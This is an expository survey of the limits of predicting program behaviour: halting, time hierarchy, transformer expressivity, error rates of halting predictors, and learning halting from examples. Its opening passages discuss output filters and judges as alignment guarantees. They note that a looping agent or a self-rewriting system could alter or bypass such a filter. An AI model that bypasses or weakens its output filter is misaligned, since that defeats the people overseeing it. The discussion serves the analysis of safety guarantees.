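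Filtering takes far less work. The system runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces any rejected output with one the judge is known to accept. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any model that always halts, but it requires extra computation and may reduce accuracy. The guarantee also depends on the judge being correct, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

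The guarantee can fail when an AI agent calls a language model in a loop, because the agent may never halt even if every call does. A judge that evaluates one output at a time may also miss harm that comes from several outputs together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop, but acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned.

They also write that ensuring that halting is decidable makes other non-trivial properties decidable. This is true if the length of inputs has a fixed limit, but not in general. A small change to one of Pérez-Acle's constructions gives a counterexample. For any P and w, write this program:

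```
read a whole number n
simulate P on w for n steps
if P has halted, print "harmful"
otherwise, print "harmless"
```

The program halts for every n, but it prints "harmful" for some n if and only if P halts on w. Predicting whether programs that always halt will ever print "harmful" is therefore as hard as the halting problem. A filter can easily handle this program because it checks each output as it appears instead of predicting them all in advance.

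*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system does not provide a guarantee for every finite system it might become. No algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying program, whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next modification. The paper concludes that a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

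That conclusion is too strong, for much the same reason as the one about containment. Suppose a system rewrites its model every night but always passes the model's outputs through the same filter. Its behaviour can keep changing indefinitely while every output is still acceptable to the judge. The designer has to ensure that the rewriting cannot alter or bypass the filter, and that each new model still halts.

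## Programs and predictors with limited time and memory

Real computers have finite memory, and halting is decidable on a machine with finite memory. Suppose m bits record everything that affects what a machine does next, including its position in the program, and no new data arrives from outside. The machine then has at most 2^m configurations. A program that has run for 2^m steps without stopping must have returned to an earlier configuration, so it will never stop. A predictor can therefore run any program for 2^m steps and answer "runs forever" if it hasn't stopped by then.

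A better method runs two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other. If both copies are ever in the same configuration while still running, the program is in an endless loop. This needs about 2m bits of memory and catches a short loop soon after it begins.

Neither method helps much in general, because 2^m is so large. A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 38 letters of plain text, has about 2 × 10^90 configurations. A program that counts through nearly all of them before stopping would take more than 10^64 years at 10^18 steps a second. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of configurations has about 41 billion digits.

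Some programs that run this long are still easy to predict. The countdown loop halts from any starting number, and the proof is equally short whether the number has three digits or ninety. The size of 2^m is a problem only for a predictor that can predict programs only by running them.

Limiting memory can also change the question. On a 300-bit machine, the Collatz loop must reach 1, enter another cycle or run out of memory, and running it long enough will show which. But if it runs out of memory, we don't learn whether the sequence would have reached 1 on a larger machine.

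A predictor that is right about every program on a machine cannot be much smaller than the machine. If the predictor's code and working memory took up only a small part of the available space, a program on the same machine could contain the predictor, run it on the program's own text and do the opposite of what it predicts.

### A program slightly slower than its predictor

The same argument works for time. Suppose a predictor takes at most 1,000,000 steps to answer "does this program halt within 1,100,000 steps?" The usual diagonal program reconstructs its own text, runs the predictor on it and does the opposite of what the predictor answers. Suppose everything except running the predictor takes 50,000 steps. The program loops forever if the answer is "yes" and halts after at most 1,050,000 steps if the answer is "no", so the predictor is wrong in both cases.

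More generally, let T(n) be the longest time the predictor takes on a text of n symbols, and c(n) the time the diagonal program needs for everything else. If the diagonal program has length n, the predictor fails for any time limit of at least T(n) + c(n). The diagonal program reconstructs its own text in time roughly proportional to n, so c(n) is small compared with T(n) if the predictor does much more than read the program once.

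No predictor can be right about all programs that run slightly longer than it does. Running a program until the time limit always gives the right answer, and no method that works for every program can be much faster. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It doesn't rule out a predictor that is fast and correct on most programs, or on all the programs someone cares about.

*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) claims that no detector can always correctly decide whether a program halts within a time limit if the detector must finish within the same limit. The paper says that an argument about program length proves this, but doesn't give the details. A detector with t steps can read at most t symbols, so it cannot distinguish two longer programs that differ only in the parts it has no time to read.

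### Which problems provably need more time

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, extends the argument from one predictor to all fast programs. In the theorem's modern form, if g(n) × log g(n) grows more slowly than f(n), some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about f(n) steps but not in g(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

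The proof describes a single problem that defeats every program running in g(n) steps:

1. Take as input the text of a program p, with comments added to bring its length to n.
2. Use an interpreter to run p on this same text, and stop the interpreter after f(n) steps.
3. If p has answered "yes" or "no", give the opposite answer. Otherwise answer "no".

Suppose a program q solved this problem in g(n) steps. If q is given its own text, with enough comments added for the interpreter to finish running it within f(n) steps, the right answer is the opposite of q's answer, so q is wrong. The logarithm in the theorem accounts for the extra steps an interpreter takes. The earlier diagonal program avoids these steps because it contains its predictor directly.

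The theorem requires that a program can compute and enforce the limit f(n) within about f(n) steps. Ordinary formulas such as n² and 2^n qualify. For some artificial limits that fail this condition, even exponentially more time solves no new problems.

The time hierarchy theorem implies that one version of time-limited halting has no *polynomial-time* solution, meaning one whose number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. In this version, the question is whether a program halts within t steps, with t written in ordinary digits. Adding one digit to t can allow ten times as many steps, so a short question can be about an exponentially long run. Every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to questions of this kind. By the theorem, some of those problems have no polynomial-time solution, so this version of halting has none either.

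If t is written as a row of t tally marks instead, the input is at least as long as the run, so running the program takes polynomial time. Most researchers expect that for some programs, even many processors working at once could not answer much sooner, but nobody has proved it.

A harder question is whether some n-bit input makes a program print "harmful" within t steps, again with t in tally marks. Checking one input is quick, but there are 2^n of them. This question is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time solution to it would give one for every problem whose "yes" answers come with quickly checkable evidence. Whether all such problems have polynomial-time solutions is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in early December 2026, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. So the claim that no polynomial-time predictor can always answer this question depends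 on the conjecture that P and NP are different.

Researchers have also relied on stronger conjectures, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a list to meet a set of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed it with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have preferred a human to find the disproof. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's computer-checked proof gives an algorithm that takes less than exponential but more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

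Finding an input that causes harm may still be hard with the new algorithm. Translating the problem into 3-SAT requires variables for the program's intermediate values as well as its input. For a long-running program, the intermediate variables can vastly outnumber the input bits, so trying every input may be faster than using the algorithm.

Less has been proved about limited memory. Deciding whether a program halts using m bits of memory is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this. The lower bounds proved without that assumption are far weaker. In 2025 Ryan Williams showed that any computation of t steps on a standard theoretical machine can run in about √(t log t) memory, which Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2025) lists among the year's most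 surprising results. Some problems solvable with m bits of memory therefore need nearly m² steps, far fewer than the exponential number many researchers expect.

### What a language model can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the model uses a mechanism called *attention* to bring information from other positions in the text to each position, then does further arithmetic on the result. One run through all the layers, a *forward pass*, produces one token. A model with 100 layers goes through the same 100 layers before producing its next token, whether the program it is given runs for ten steps or ten billion.

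*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute with a fixed number of layers by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The most relevant class is TC⁰. Its circuits have a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Their gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort numbers.

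William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal were among the researchers who proved that a forward pass can compute only functions in TC⁰ if the model stores each number in roughly log n bits for a text of n tokens. The proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer. The hardest operation is averaging n numbers, which is why the circuit needs majority gates. Connecting the circuits for a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

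Tracing a program for n steps seems to need more than fixed depth, because each step depends on the one before. But as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. So the claim that one forward pass cannot trace every n-step program is still a conjecture.

Researchers have proved some limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. TC⁰ circuits can be evaluated with so little memory that they cannot solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of it. Therefore, no transformer of this kind can determine in one pass, for every m and every program, whether the program halts using m bits of memory, if the question includes m tally marks. A model that stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text, is weaker still, because its forward pass corresponds to circuits without majority gates. Those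 circuits cannot determine whether most of a long list of bits are 1, so the model must make mistakes about a program that counts the 1s in its data and halts only if they are in the majority.

A model can do more if it writes intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, because each new token requires another forward pass that can read the earlier tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a model with about log n intermediate tokens is still within TC⁰. With a number of tokens proportional to n, a slightly idealised transformer can do at most about n² steps of ordinary computation, and with a polynomial number it can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

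The proof shows how a transformer can trace another machine, such as a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token the model writes records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To work out the next step, the model adds up the movements so far to locate the head, finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place, and reads the symbol written there, so the list of tokens replaces the tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a 2026 result that extends this to the form of attention in common use, showing that such transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they have unlimited intermediate tokens.

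Adding meaningless tokens to the input helps less. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, studied models whose input is padded with filler symbols, such as a row of dots. The fillers let the model do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. With a polynomial number of fillers, one pass can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that what padded models can solve barely depends on the type of attention or the width of the model, and depends much more on precision and depth.

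Svete and colleagues also analysed models that run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. If the number of repetitions grows as a fixed power of log n, these models can solve problems that many processors working at once can solve quickly. It is not known whether those problems include every problem solvable in polynomial time, the same open question that arose with the tally-mark version of halting.

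These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real model has a maximum input length, and the theorems don't identify where it will fail within that length. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The time-limited diagonal argument applies to any model design. If a model can generate up to a million intermediate tokens, a program can run the model to that limit and then do the opposite of what it predicts, taking only slightly longer than the model does.

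### A billion passes through one loop

The following program is short enough for any model to read. M stands for a particular prime number of 300 bits, or about 90 digits:

```
x = 3
repeat 1,000,000,000 times:
    replace x by the remainder of x · x + 1 divided by M
if x is even, stop
otherwise, loop forever
```

The loop itself ends, so whether the program halts depends only on whether the final x is even. An ordinary computer can find out in minutes by running the loop. No known method is much faster, and extra processors don't help much because each pass needs the result of the one before.

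Waiting for a repeated value doesn't help either. If the values behave like random ones, the first repeat should come after roughly 10^45 passes. A model that wrote down every value of x, at three digits per token, would need about 30 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that would take almost ten years, even if the model wrote nothing else to do the arithmetic.

Removing "+ 1" makes the final value of x much easier to predict, although the program looks almost the same. The loop then only squares x, so after k passes x is the remainder when 3^(2^k) is divided by M. By Fermat's little theorem, 3^(M−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by M, so only the remainder of the exponent 2^k divided by M − 1 matters. Repeated squaring finds that remainder, and then the final value of x, in fewer than a thousand multiplications, whereas running the loop takes a billion.

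The original loop may also have a shortcut. A predictor could store the answer for this particular program, so the interesting question is whether one method works quickly for every choice of M, starting value and number of passes. The loop uses very little memory, so a proof that this general problem has no polynomial-time solution would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

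### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than following it step by step. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, he recalls that a picture of Rule 30, a simple system, led him to the idea.

Rule 30 starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. Each new row depends only on the row above. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern.

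Of the first billion cells in this column, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white, according to Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). One of the three prize problems is to determine whether finding the nth cell requires work at least proportional to n. The direct method takes far more work because it updates a triangle of cells whose number grows with n². In May 2026, Elementary CA Zoo's web page *Elementary CAs* listed all three problems as unproved.

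Irreducibility is proved in a more limited sense. Some simple systems are *universal*, which means they can run any program if they start in a suitable state. If a universal system runs programs without much slowdown, the time-limited diagonal argument shows that no single method can predict all its runs much faster than the system itself. A faster method could still exist for any particular starting state.

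Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are capable of equally sophisticated computation. The principle is a conjecture, and part of it is hard to state precisely enough to prove. In 2007, Alex Smith proved that a Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. Stephen Wolfram, LLC's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* presents this result as new evidence for the principle. According to Scientific American's *A New Kind of Science Author Pays Brainy Undergrad $25,000*, computation experts at the time saw little sign that Wolfram's ideas had gained acceptance.

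Smith's result shows that a very simple machine can run any program. It does not show that most simple systems can, or that there is no shortcut for predicting Rule 30 when it starts from one black cell. The nearly equal counts of black and white cells don't rule out a shortcut either, since a column that alternated between the two colours would have equal counts and be trivial to predict.

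## How often a predictor must fail, and what it can learn from examples

Every halting predictor has infinitely many hard programs, but those could still be a tiny share of all programs. There are infinitely many square numbers, for example, but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers. Whether hard programs are rare depends on the programming language and how we count.

### Machines that fall off their tapes

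Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a very simple predictor is right about almost all Turing machines of one common type. These machines have a tape of cells that has a left end and extends forever to the right. Every cell initially contains 0, and the head starts on the leftmost cell. A machine has n ordinary states and a halt state. Its program is a table that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of an ordinary state and a symbol, 0 or 1, under the head. If the head moves left from the leftmost cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without reaching the halt state.

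The predictor runs an n-state machine until it halts, its head falls off the tape or it enters some state for the second time, which takes at most n steps. It outputs "halts" if the machine halts, "doesn't halt" if the head falls off and "I don't know" if a state repeats. As n grows, the share of n-state machines that get "I don't know" approaches zero.

If a machine's table is filled in at random, the head is equally likely to go left or right each time the machine enters a new state, because nothing that has happened so far depends on that state's entries. A machine with many states is unlikely to repeat one soon, so its head starts out on a random walk. On a tape with one end, a head moving in a random walk eventually falls off with probability 1.

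Half of all machines fall off the tape at the first step. Only about 8% of random walks are still on the tape after 100 steps, and a machine with a million states has at most about a 0.5% chance of halting or repeating a state by then. So more than 91% of million-state machines fall off within 100 steps.

Hamkins and Miasnikov call it unsatisfactory that their proof depends on the type of machine. It relies on the machine's head falling off the end of the tape, which can't happen when the tape is endless in both directions. For machines with two-way tapes, they could show only that about 13.5% (1/e²) are easy, namely those whose instruction tables don't contain the halt state. *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) still listed the two-way version as open. Valmari reports that the share of hard machines cannot shrink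 exponentially fast with either kind of tape, because adding states that a machine never enters turns one hard machine into many larger ones.

Other undecidable problems are also easy for most random cases. In the Post correspondence problem, we get a list of pairs of words and must say whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same text when we join its first words as when we join its second words. Any solution has to begin with a pair in which one word is the beginning of the other. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) shows that random lists rarely contain such a pair. With 20 pairs of random words of up to 20 letters, in a two-letter alphabet, fewer than 0.05% of lists contain one, and the answer for all the others is "no".

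### Languages that make halting easy

A proof that relies on Turing machine heads falling off their tapes is probably not what someone wants when they ask whether hard programs are rare. Valmari calls this kind of result "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that the proof works for a reason that has little to do with the question.

Valmari's clearest example is an invented language called SpaciousC++, which has the same syntax as C++. If the first half of a program is all spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++. Otherwise it halts at once. Any C++ program can be translated into SpaciousC++ by putting enough spaces in front of it, so the new language can express everything C++ can, and halting is still undecidable. But almost no long program starts with that many spaces. A predictor that answers "I don't know" when the first half is blank and "halts" when it isn't will never be wrong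 and will answer "halts" nearly every time, but it will answer "I don't know" for all the translated C++ programs, which are the only interesting ones.

A language can also produce this effect less obviously. Suppose a compiler stops reading at the end of the program and ignores any text that follows. Most long files that compile are then short programs followed by ignored text. Suppose the question is whether a program halts on the empty input. Valmari proves that, for any error rate above zero, a finite table of correct answers for short programs is enough to keep errors at or below that rate at every length. The table no longer works if the question is whether a program halts on its own text, because the ignored text is now part of the input. Valmari proves that there is then a positive error rate that every predictor reaches at infinitely many lengths.

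### Optimal languages and Kolmogorov complexity

Bienvenu and colleagues exclude languages like SpaciousC++ by requiring that a language allow programs nearly as short as those in any other language. Their programs are strings of 0s and 1s that take no input. A language U is *optimal* if, for every other language V, there is a constant c, the same for every output, such that anything an n-bit program in V produces can be produced by a program in U of at most n + c bits. SpaciousC++ isn't optimal, because its spaces double a program's length.

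One way to make an optimal language is to let each file consist of a program followed by raw data that the program can read. We can mark where the program ends by, for example, writing each of its bits twice and then writing 01. To translate a program from a language V, we put an interpreter for V first and the V-program in the data. This adds the length of the encoded interpreter, which is the same for every V-program.

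C++ source code cannot store data this densely. As Valmari points out, a quotation mark inside quoted text takes more than one character, so the extra length grows with the amount of data. Theorems about optimal languages therefore don't automatically apply to C++.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed optimal language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 n-bit strings can be output by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Switching to another optimal language changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant.

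### Error rates in an optimal language

Bienvenu and colleagues define a predictor's error rate at length n as the share of programs of at most n bits for which it gives a wrong answer or no answer. They include shorter programs because an optimal language might, for instance, have no halting programs of even length, which would make every even length easy to predict.

They first prove that each predictor's error rate stays above some positive bound at all sufficiently large lengths. Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. The proof shows that a very accurate predictor would allow us to describe H in fewer bits than it needs:

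1. If we know n and H, we can run all programs of at most n bits in parallel until H of them have halted. We then know that the rest never will.
2. We can list the outputs of those H programs and choose the first string that isn't on the list. No program of at most n bits outputs this string, so its complexity is more than n.
3. We made the string from n and H. So H must take at least about n bits to describe, even for someone who already knows n, since otherwise the string would have a program of fewer than n bits.
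4. Now suppose a predictor fails on at most one in 2^d of these programs. We run it on all of them in parallel until no more than that share is without an answer, and count the "halts" answers. The count differs from H by at most a small multiple of 2^(n−d).
5. Writing down the difference takes about n − d bits. If we add the predictor's code and a short note of the value of d, we have a complete description of H.
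6. By step 3, this description has at least about n bits. So d cannot be much larger than the number of bits in the predictor's code.

If the predictor's code has L bits, the proof guarantees only that its error rate is at least about 2^(−L). For a language model with a trillion bits of weights, that is far too small to matter. The result doesn't rule out a large predictor being right about nearly all programs of any length that people will use.

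Storing even a few bits can make a predictor much more accurate for a given maximum program length, n. Suppose it stores the first 20 binary digits of H and replaces the rest with zeros. It can run all programs of at most n bits until that many have halted, then answer "runs forever" for the others. It will be wrong about fewer than one program in a million, although it may take an extremely long time to answer. But H is different for the next length, so the predictor may need different digits.

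The second result gives a single positive bound for all predictors for the language. Each predictor's error rate reaches this bound at infinitely many lengths, however long its code is. The proof uses lengths n whose binary digits begin with the predictor's code. Step 5 allows the description of H to use n for free, so at these lengths the description does not have to include the code. For a model with a trillion bits of weights that we cannot compress much, such an n has about a trillion binary digits. The failures may begin at much shorter lengths, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

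The third result is that for any error rate above zero, some predictor achieves it at infinitely many lengths. As program length n increases, the share of programs that halt never settles to a limit, but there is a highest level that it keeps coming close to. The programmer stores a number r just below that level. The predictor searches for lengths at which at least a share r of the programs halt, waits until that many have halted, and answers "runs forever" for the rest. When these lengths are large enough, few of the remaining programs halt, so few of its answers are wrong. A suitable r always exists, but the proof gives no way to compute it.

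Predictors that may decline to answer but are never wrong can do worse, depending on the language. Suppose a program that always finishes can translate every program from any other language into the language, including programs that never halt, while adding at most a constant number of bits. The language with data blocks has this property. Then every such predictor fails to answer for at least a fixed share of programs at all large enough lengths.

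The proof uses strings whose complexity is less than half their length. These strings are rare, but a predictor that is never wrong can confirm only finitely many strings as being outside this group. If it could confirm infinitely many, a short program could search for a very long confirmed string and print it, so that string would have low complexity and belong to the group. Whether a string belongs to the group can be translated into a halting question, so the predictor must leave nearly all of these halting questions unanswered.

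Bienvenu and colleagues show that the first two results also hold for randomized predictors, if the error rate is averaged over the coin tosses as well as the programs. The proof is the same except that it adds up each program's probability of getting the answer "halts" instead of counting answers. The one small exception is a predictor that tosses its coins once and uses the results for every program. It has some chance of an error rate that comes arbitrarily close to zero at some lengths, but even then the rate must reach a common positive bound at infinitely many others.

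### Learning halting from examples

People usually want a predictor for programs from a particular source, such as submissions to a programming course. Lathrop (1996), in *On the Learnability of the Uncomputable*, proved that for any source with fixed probabilities, a learner can use labelled examples to predict halting with any desired accuracy and confidence below 100%.

A predictor can learn a simple time threshold from examples. It draws programs from the source at random until 300 of them are ones that halt, runs those 300, and sets t to the largest number of steps that any of them takes. To classify a new program, it runs the program for t steps and answers "halts" if the program has stopped and "runs forever" otherwise. It is wrong only about programs that halt after more than t steps.

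With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the halting programs that the source produces later will run for more than t steps. The value t is too small only if none of the 300 sampled programs is among the slowest 1% of halting programs, which has a probability of at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require a sample of about 3,000 halting programs.

Unlike these sample sizes, t depends on the source. It might be a few thousand steps for beginners' exercises and many trillions for climate simulations. Lathrop's bound on the expected learning time therefore depends on the length and running time of the source's slower halting programs. Both are always finite, but nothing limits them in advance, so Lathrop describes halting as learnable, but not in polynomial time.

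Calude and Dumitrescu develop a similar method in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*. In one of their examples, the user samples 100,000 halting programs and takes the 99,500th shortest running time as the threshold. With about 99.3% confidence, at most 1% of halting programs run longer than this. If the threshold is the longest time instead, 498 programs are enough for the same guarantee, but the threshold varies more between samples. An earlier version of their method, in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (2018), required the user to assume a probability distribution for running times, a choice they later described as subjective and hard to justify.

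### Who supplies the labels?

The threshold method needs a random sample of halting programs, so someone has to know which programs halt. In Lathrop's theorem, every example is correctly labelled "halts" or "never halts". The learner uses these labels to determine which programs it can safely run to the end. No program can provide these labels for every possible source, since that would solve the halting problem.

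A person or an automatic tool can sometimes prove that a program never halts. A person can also build programs around loops that clearly end or clearly don't, so that their behaviour is known from the start. Labels obtained in these ways are reliable, but the programs may be easier to classify than the ones the predictor is later used on.

Another common shortcut is a time-out, such as running each program for a minute and labelling it "never halts" if it is still running. The sample of halping programs then contains none that need more than a minute, so t is at most a minute, and the guarantee covers only programs that halt within that time. A model trained on these labels learns to predict whether a program halts within a minute rather than whether it ever halts. Tests that use the same time-out will not reveal the difference, because their labels contain the same mistakes.

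One of Calude and Dumitrescu's three implementations does not sample halting programs at random. To save time, it runs many programs in parallel up to a feasible limit and uses those that have halted as its sample, which excludes programs that would halt later.

### Why the two results don't conflict

Lathrop's result is compatible with the theorem by Bienvenu and colleagues that every predictor's error rate reaches a common positive bound at infinitely many program lengths. Lathrop looks for a predictor that suits a given source of programs, whereas the theorem is about how a fixed predictor performs as programs get longer.

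For each value of n, choosing at random from all programs of at most n bits gives a different source. The threshold method works for all these sources, but each needs its own threshold. A predictor that keeps the threshold it learned for 100-bit programs will eventually do badly as the programs get longer.

A single source can also produce programs of every length, provided it rarely produces long ones. Suppose a source chooses the length n with probability 1/2^n, then picks an n-bit program at random. More than 99% of the programs it produces have at most seven bits, and only 254 different programs are that short. A table of 254 correct answers therefore gives an accuracy above 99%. The table has no answers for 100-bit programs, but the source hardly ever produces one.

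For any source that produces programs with fixed probabilities, some finite list of programs accounts for at least 99% of its output, so a finite table recording their behaviour is at least 99% accurate. One can also find an accurate predictor by sampling from the source, without writing the table.

### How long to wait

The right threshold varies greatly between sources, and no program can calculate it for every source from a description of that source. Suppose one could, and that it always returned a time t such that fewer than 1% of the source's halting programs run for more than t steps. For any program P, we could describe a source that produces only P. If P halts, it must do so within t steps, since otherwise 100% of the source's halting programs would run longer than that. We could therefore find out whether P ever halts by running it for t steps.

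The *busy beaver function* measures how long such waits can be. BB(n) is the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. It grows faster than any computable function. No program can compute an upper bound on BB(n) for every n, because running an n-bit program for that many steps would then show whether it halts.

Waiting for most halting programs to finish takes less time than waiting for all of them, but the time still grows like the busy beaver function, BB. Bienvenu and colleagues show that it takes roughly BB(k) steps, with at most logarithmic corrections to k, until the halting programs still running make up only about one in 2^k of all programs of at most n bits. For example, after BB(n/2) steps, about 2^(n/2) programs that will eventually halt are still running, up to a constant factor. Halving this fraction of unfinished halting programs adds about one to k, which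 may multiply the waiting time by an enormous factor.

With sampling, the learner does not need to calculate the threshold. If someone supplies halting programs from the source, the learner can run them and measure how long they take. For the source that produces only P, the learner knows from one example correctly labelled "halts" that it can run P to the end.

### Learners that have to be programs

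The standard theory of learning from examples often leaves out whether a computer could carry out the learning. A class of classifiers is *PAC learnable* (probably approximately correct) if some learner can, with high probability, choose a classifier from the class with error close to the lowest in the class. The number of examples the learner needs must depend only on the accuracy and confidence we want, not on the source of the examples.

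A class is PAC learnable exactly when its *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible combination. In the definition of PAC learning, the learner can be any mathematical function from examples to classifiers, including one that no program can compute. *Computable PAC learning*, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, requires the learner to be a program.

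That requirement can make an easy class unlearnable. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, describes an example from Agarwal and colleagues. For each whole number i, the class contains one classifier, which labels 2i "yes", labels 2i + 1 "yes" if program number i halts on input i, and labels every other number "no".

A single "yes" example reveals i, so the learner needs very few examples. But it must then choose the classifier for that i, which means deciding how to label 2i + 1. To get that right for every i, it would have to solve the halting problem.

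This difficulty disappears if the learner may choose a classifier from outside the class. It can then choose one that outputs "yes" for the numbers labelled "yes" in the examples and "no" for everything else. If 2i + 1 never appeared among many examples, it is probably rare in the source, so a mistake about it will reduce accuracy only slightly. A learner can predict halting with high accuracy for a similar reason, because it can ignore slow programs if the source rarely produces them.

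Sterkenburg proved that there is a PAC learnable class that no program can learn, even when it may choose classifiers from outside the class and even though another program can list the class's members. In *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024) say that the known examples of classes that are PAC learnable but not computably PAC learnable are unnatural.

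A learner that is a program can also need far more examples. In *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, Soloveichik (2008) considers the class of all programs that always answer yes or no. This class has infinite VC dimension, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every source of examples, and Soloveichik lets the learner decide when it has seen enough.

The learner goes through a list of all programs and runs them in parallel on the examples. It stops when some program passes its test, which means getting all of the first m(i) examples right if it is number i on the list. The formula is

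m(i) = (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6)) / ε, rounded up,

where ε is the error we will accept and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Programs later on the list have to pass a longer test, because testing more programs gives more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. The extra length is modest. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first program needs to get 350 examples right and the millionth needs 3,113.

This learner always finishes if the classifier that produced the labels is a program that always answers. For instance, it can learn to predict whether programs halt within a million steps. The theorem does not cover whether programs ever halt, because no program answers that question correctly in every case. The method is also far too slow to use in practice.

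The number of examples also depends heavily on the source. The right classifier may come early on the list but take a very long time to run. The learner cannot tell whether that program is slow or will never finish, so it has to keep testing later programs, which need more examples. If an oracle told the learner which runs would finish, it could test the programs one at a time, and m(i) examples would be enough, where i is the position of the right classifier.

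Soloveichik proves that every learning program of this kind has the same problem. For each one, there is a classifier that simulates the learner and assigns the labels that make it draw the most examples. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, for any number of examples, such as a billion, some source makes the learner draw more than that with a probability of at least 88%. The classifier stays the same and only the source changes. As in the diagonal argument, the construction works because one program can contain another.

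### When the source changes

A learned threshold comes with a guarantee only for new programs from the same source, but a slight change in the source can raise the error rate only slightly. If fewer than 1% of the old source's programs halt after more than t steps, and the new source makes no program more than five times as likely as before, then the predictor's error rate on the new source is below 5%.

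No such limit holds if the new source produces programs that the old one never did. Suppose a programming course adds an assignment on breaking codes, and a tenth of the submissions are now long searches that all halt, but only after t steps. The predictor gets all of these wrong. If its error rate on the other submissions is still just under 1%, its overall error rate is now almost 11%.

The user may not notice, because all the new mistakes are "runs forever" answers, and disproving one takes either a proof that the program halts or a run long enough to see it stop. A rise in the share of "runs forever" answers is a warning sign, but it could also mean that more students are writing endless loops. To find out which, someone has to label a fresh sample of programs without using the old threshold. Even a fresh sample gives no lasting guarantee if the source reacts to the predictor, as when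 an attacker changes each program after seeing the previous answer.

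## The repeated game between a predictor and a program that evades it

An attacker who rewrites a program after each prediction plays a repeated game against the predictor. The diagonal program wins a single round because it runs a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of what the copy predicts. Over many rounds, the predictor can also learn from the evader's past behaviour. The winner then depends on details that matter less in a single round, such as whether a program may run forever.

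### Scriven's argument and the reply

Philosophers first discussed this game with people as the players. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a person who wants to prove a predictor wrong. The person has all the predictor's information about them and enough time to work out what it implies before choosing. They can repeat the predictor's reasoning, find the prediction even if the predictor keeps it secret, and do something else. So the predictor's information yields either a false prediction or none.

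The argument works only if the person values surprising the predictor more than the difference between their best and worst options. For example, someone choosing between $10 and $7 must value the surprise at more than $3.

Expecting defiance and reversing its first answer doesn't help the predictor, because the person can copy the reversal too. One objection is that an observer who watches both sides could predict the outcome. Scriven replies that the person may want to defy the observer too, although someone with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once.

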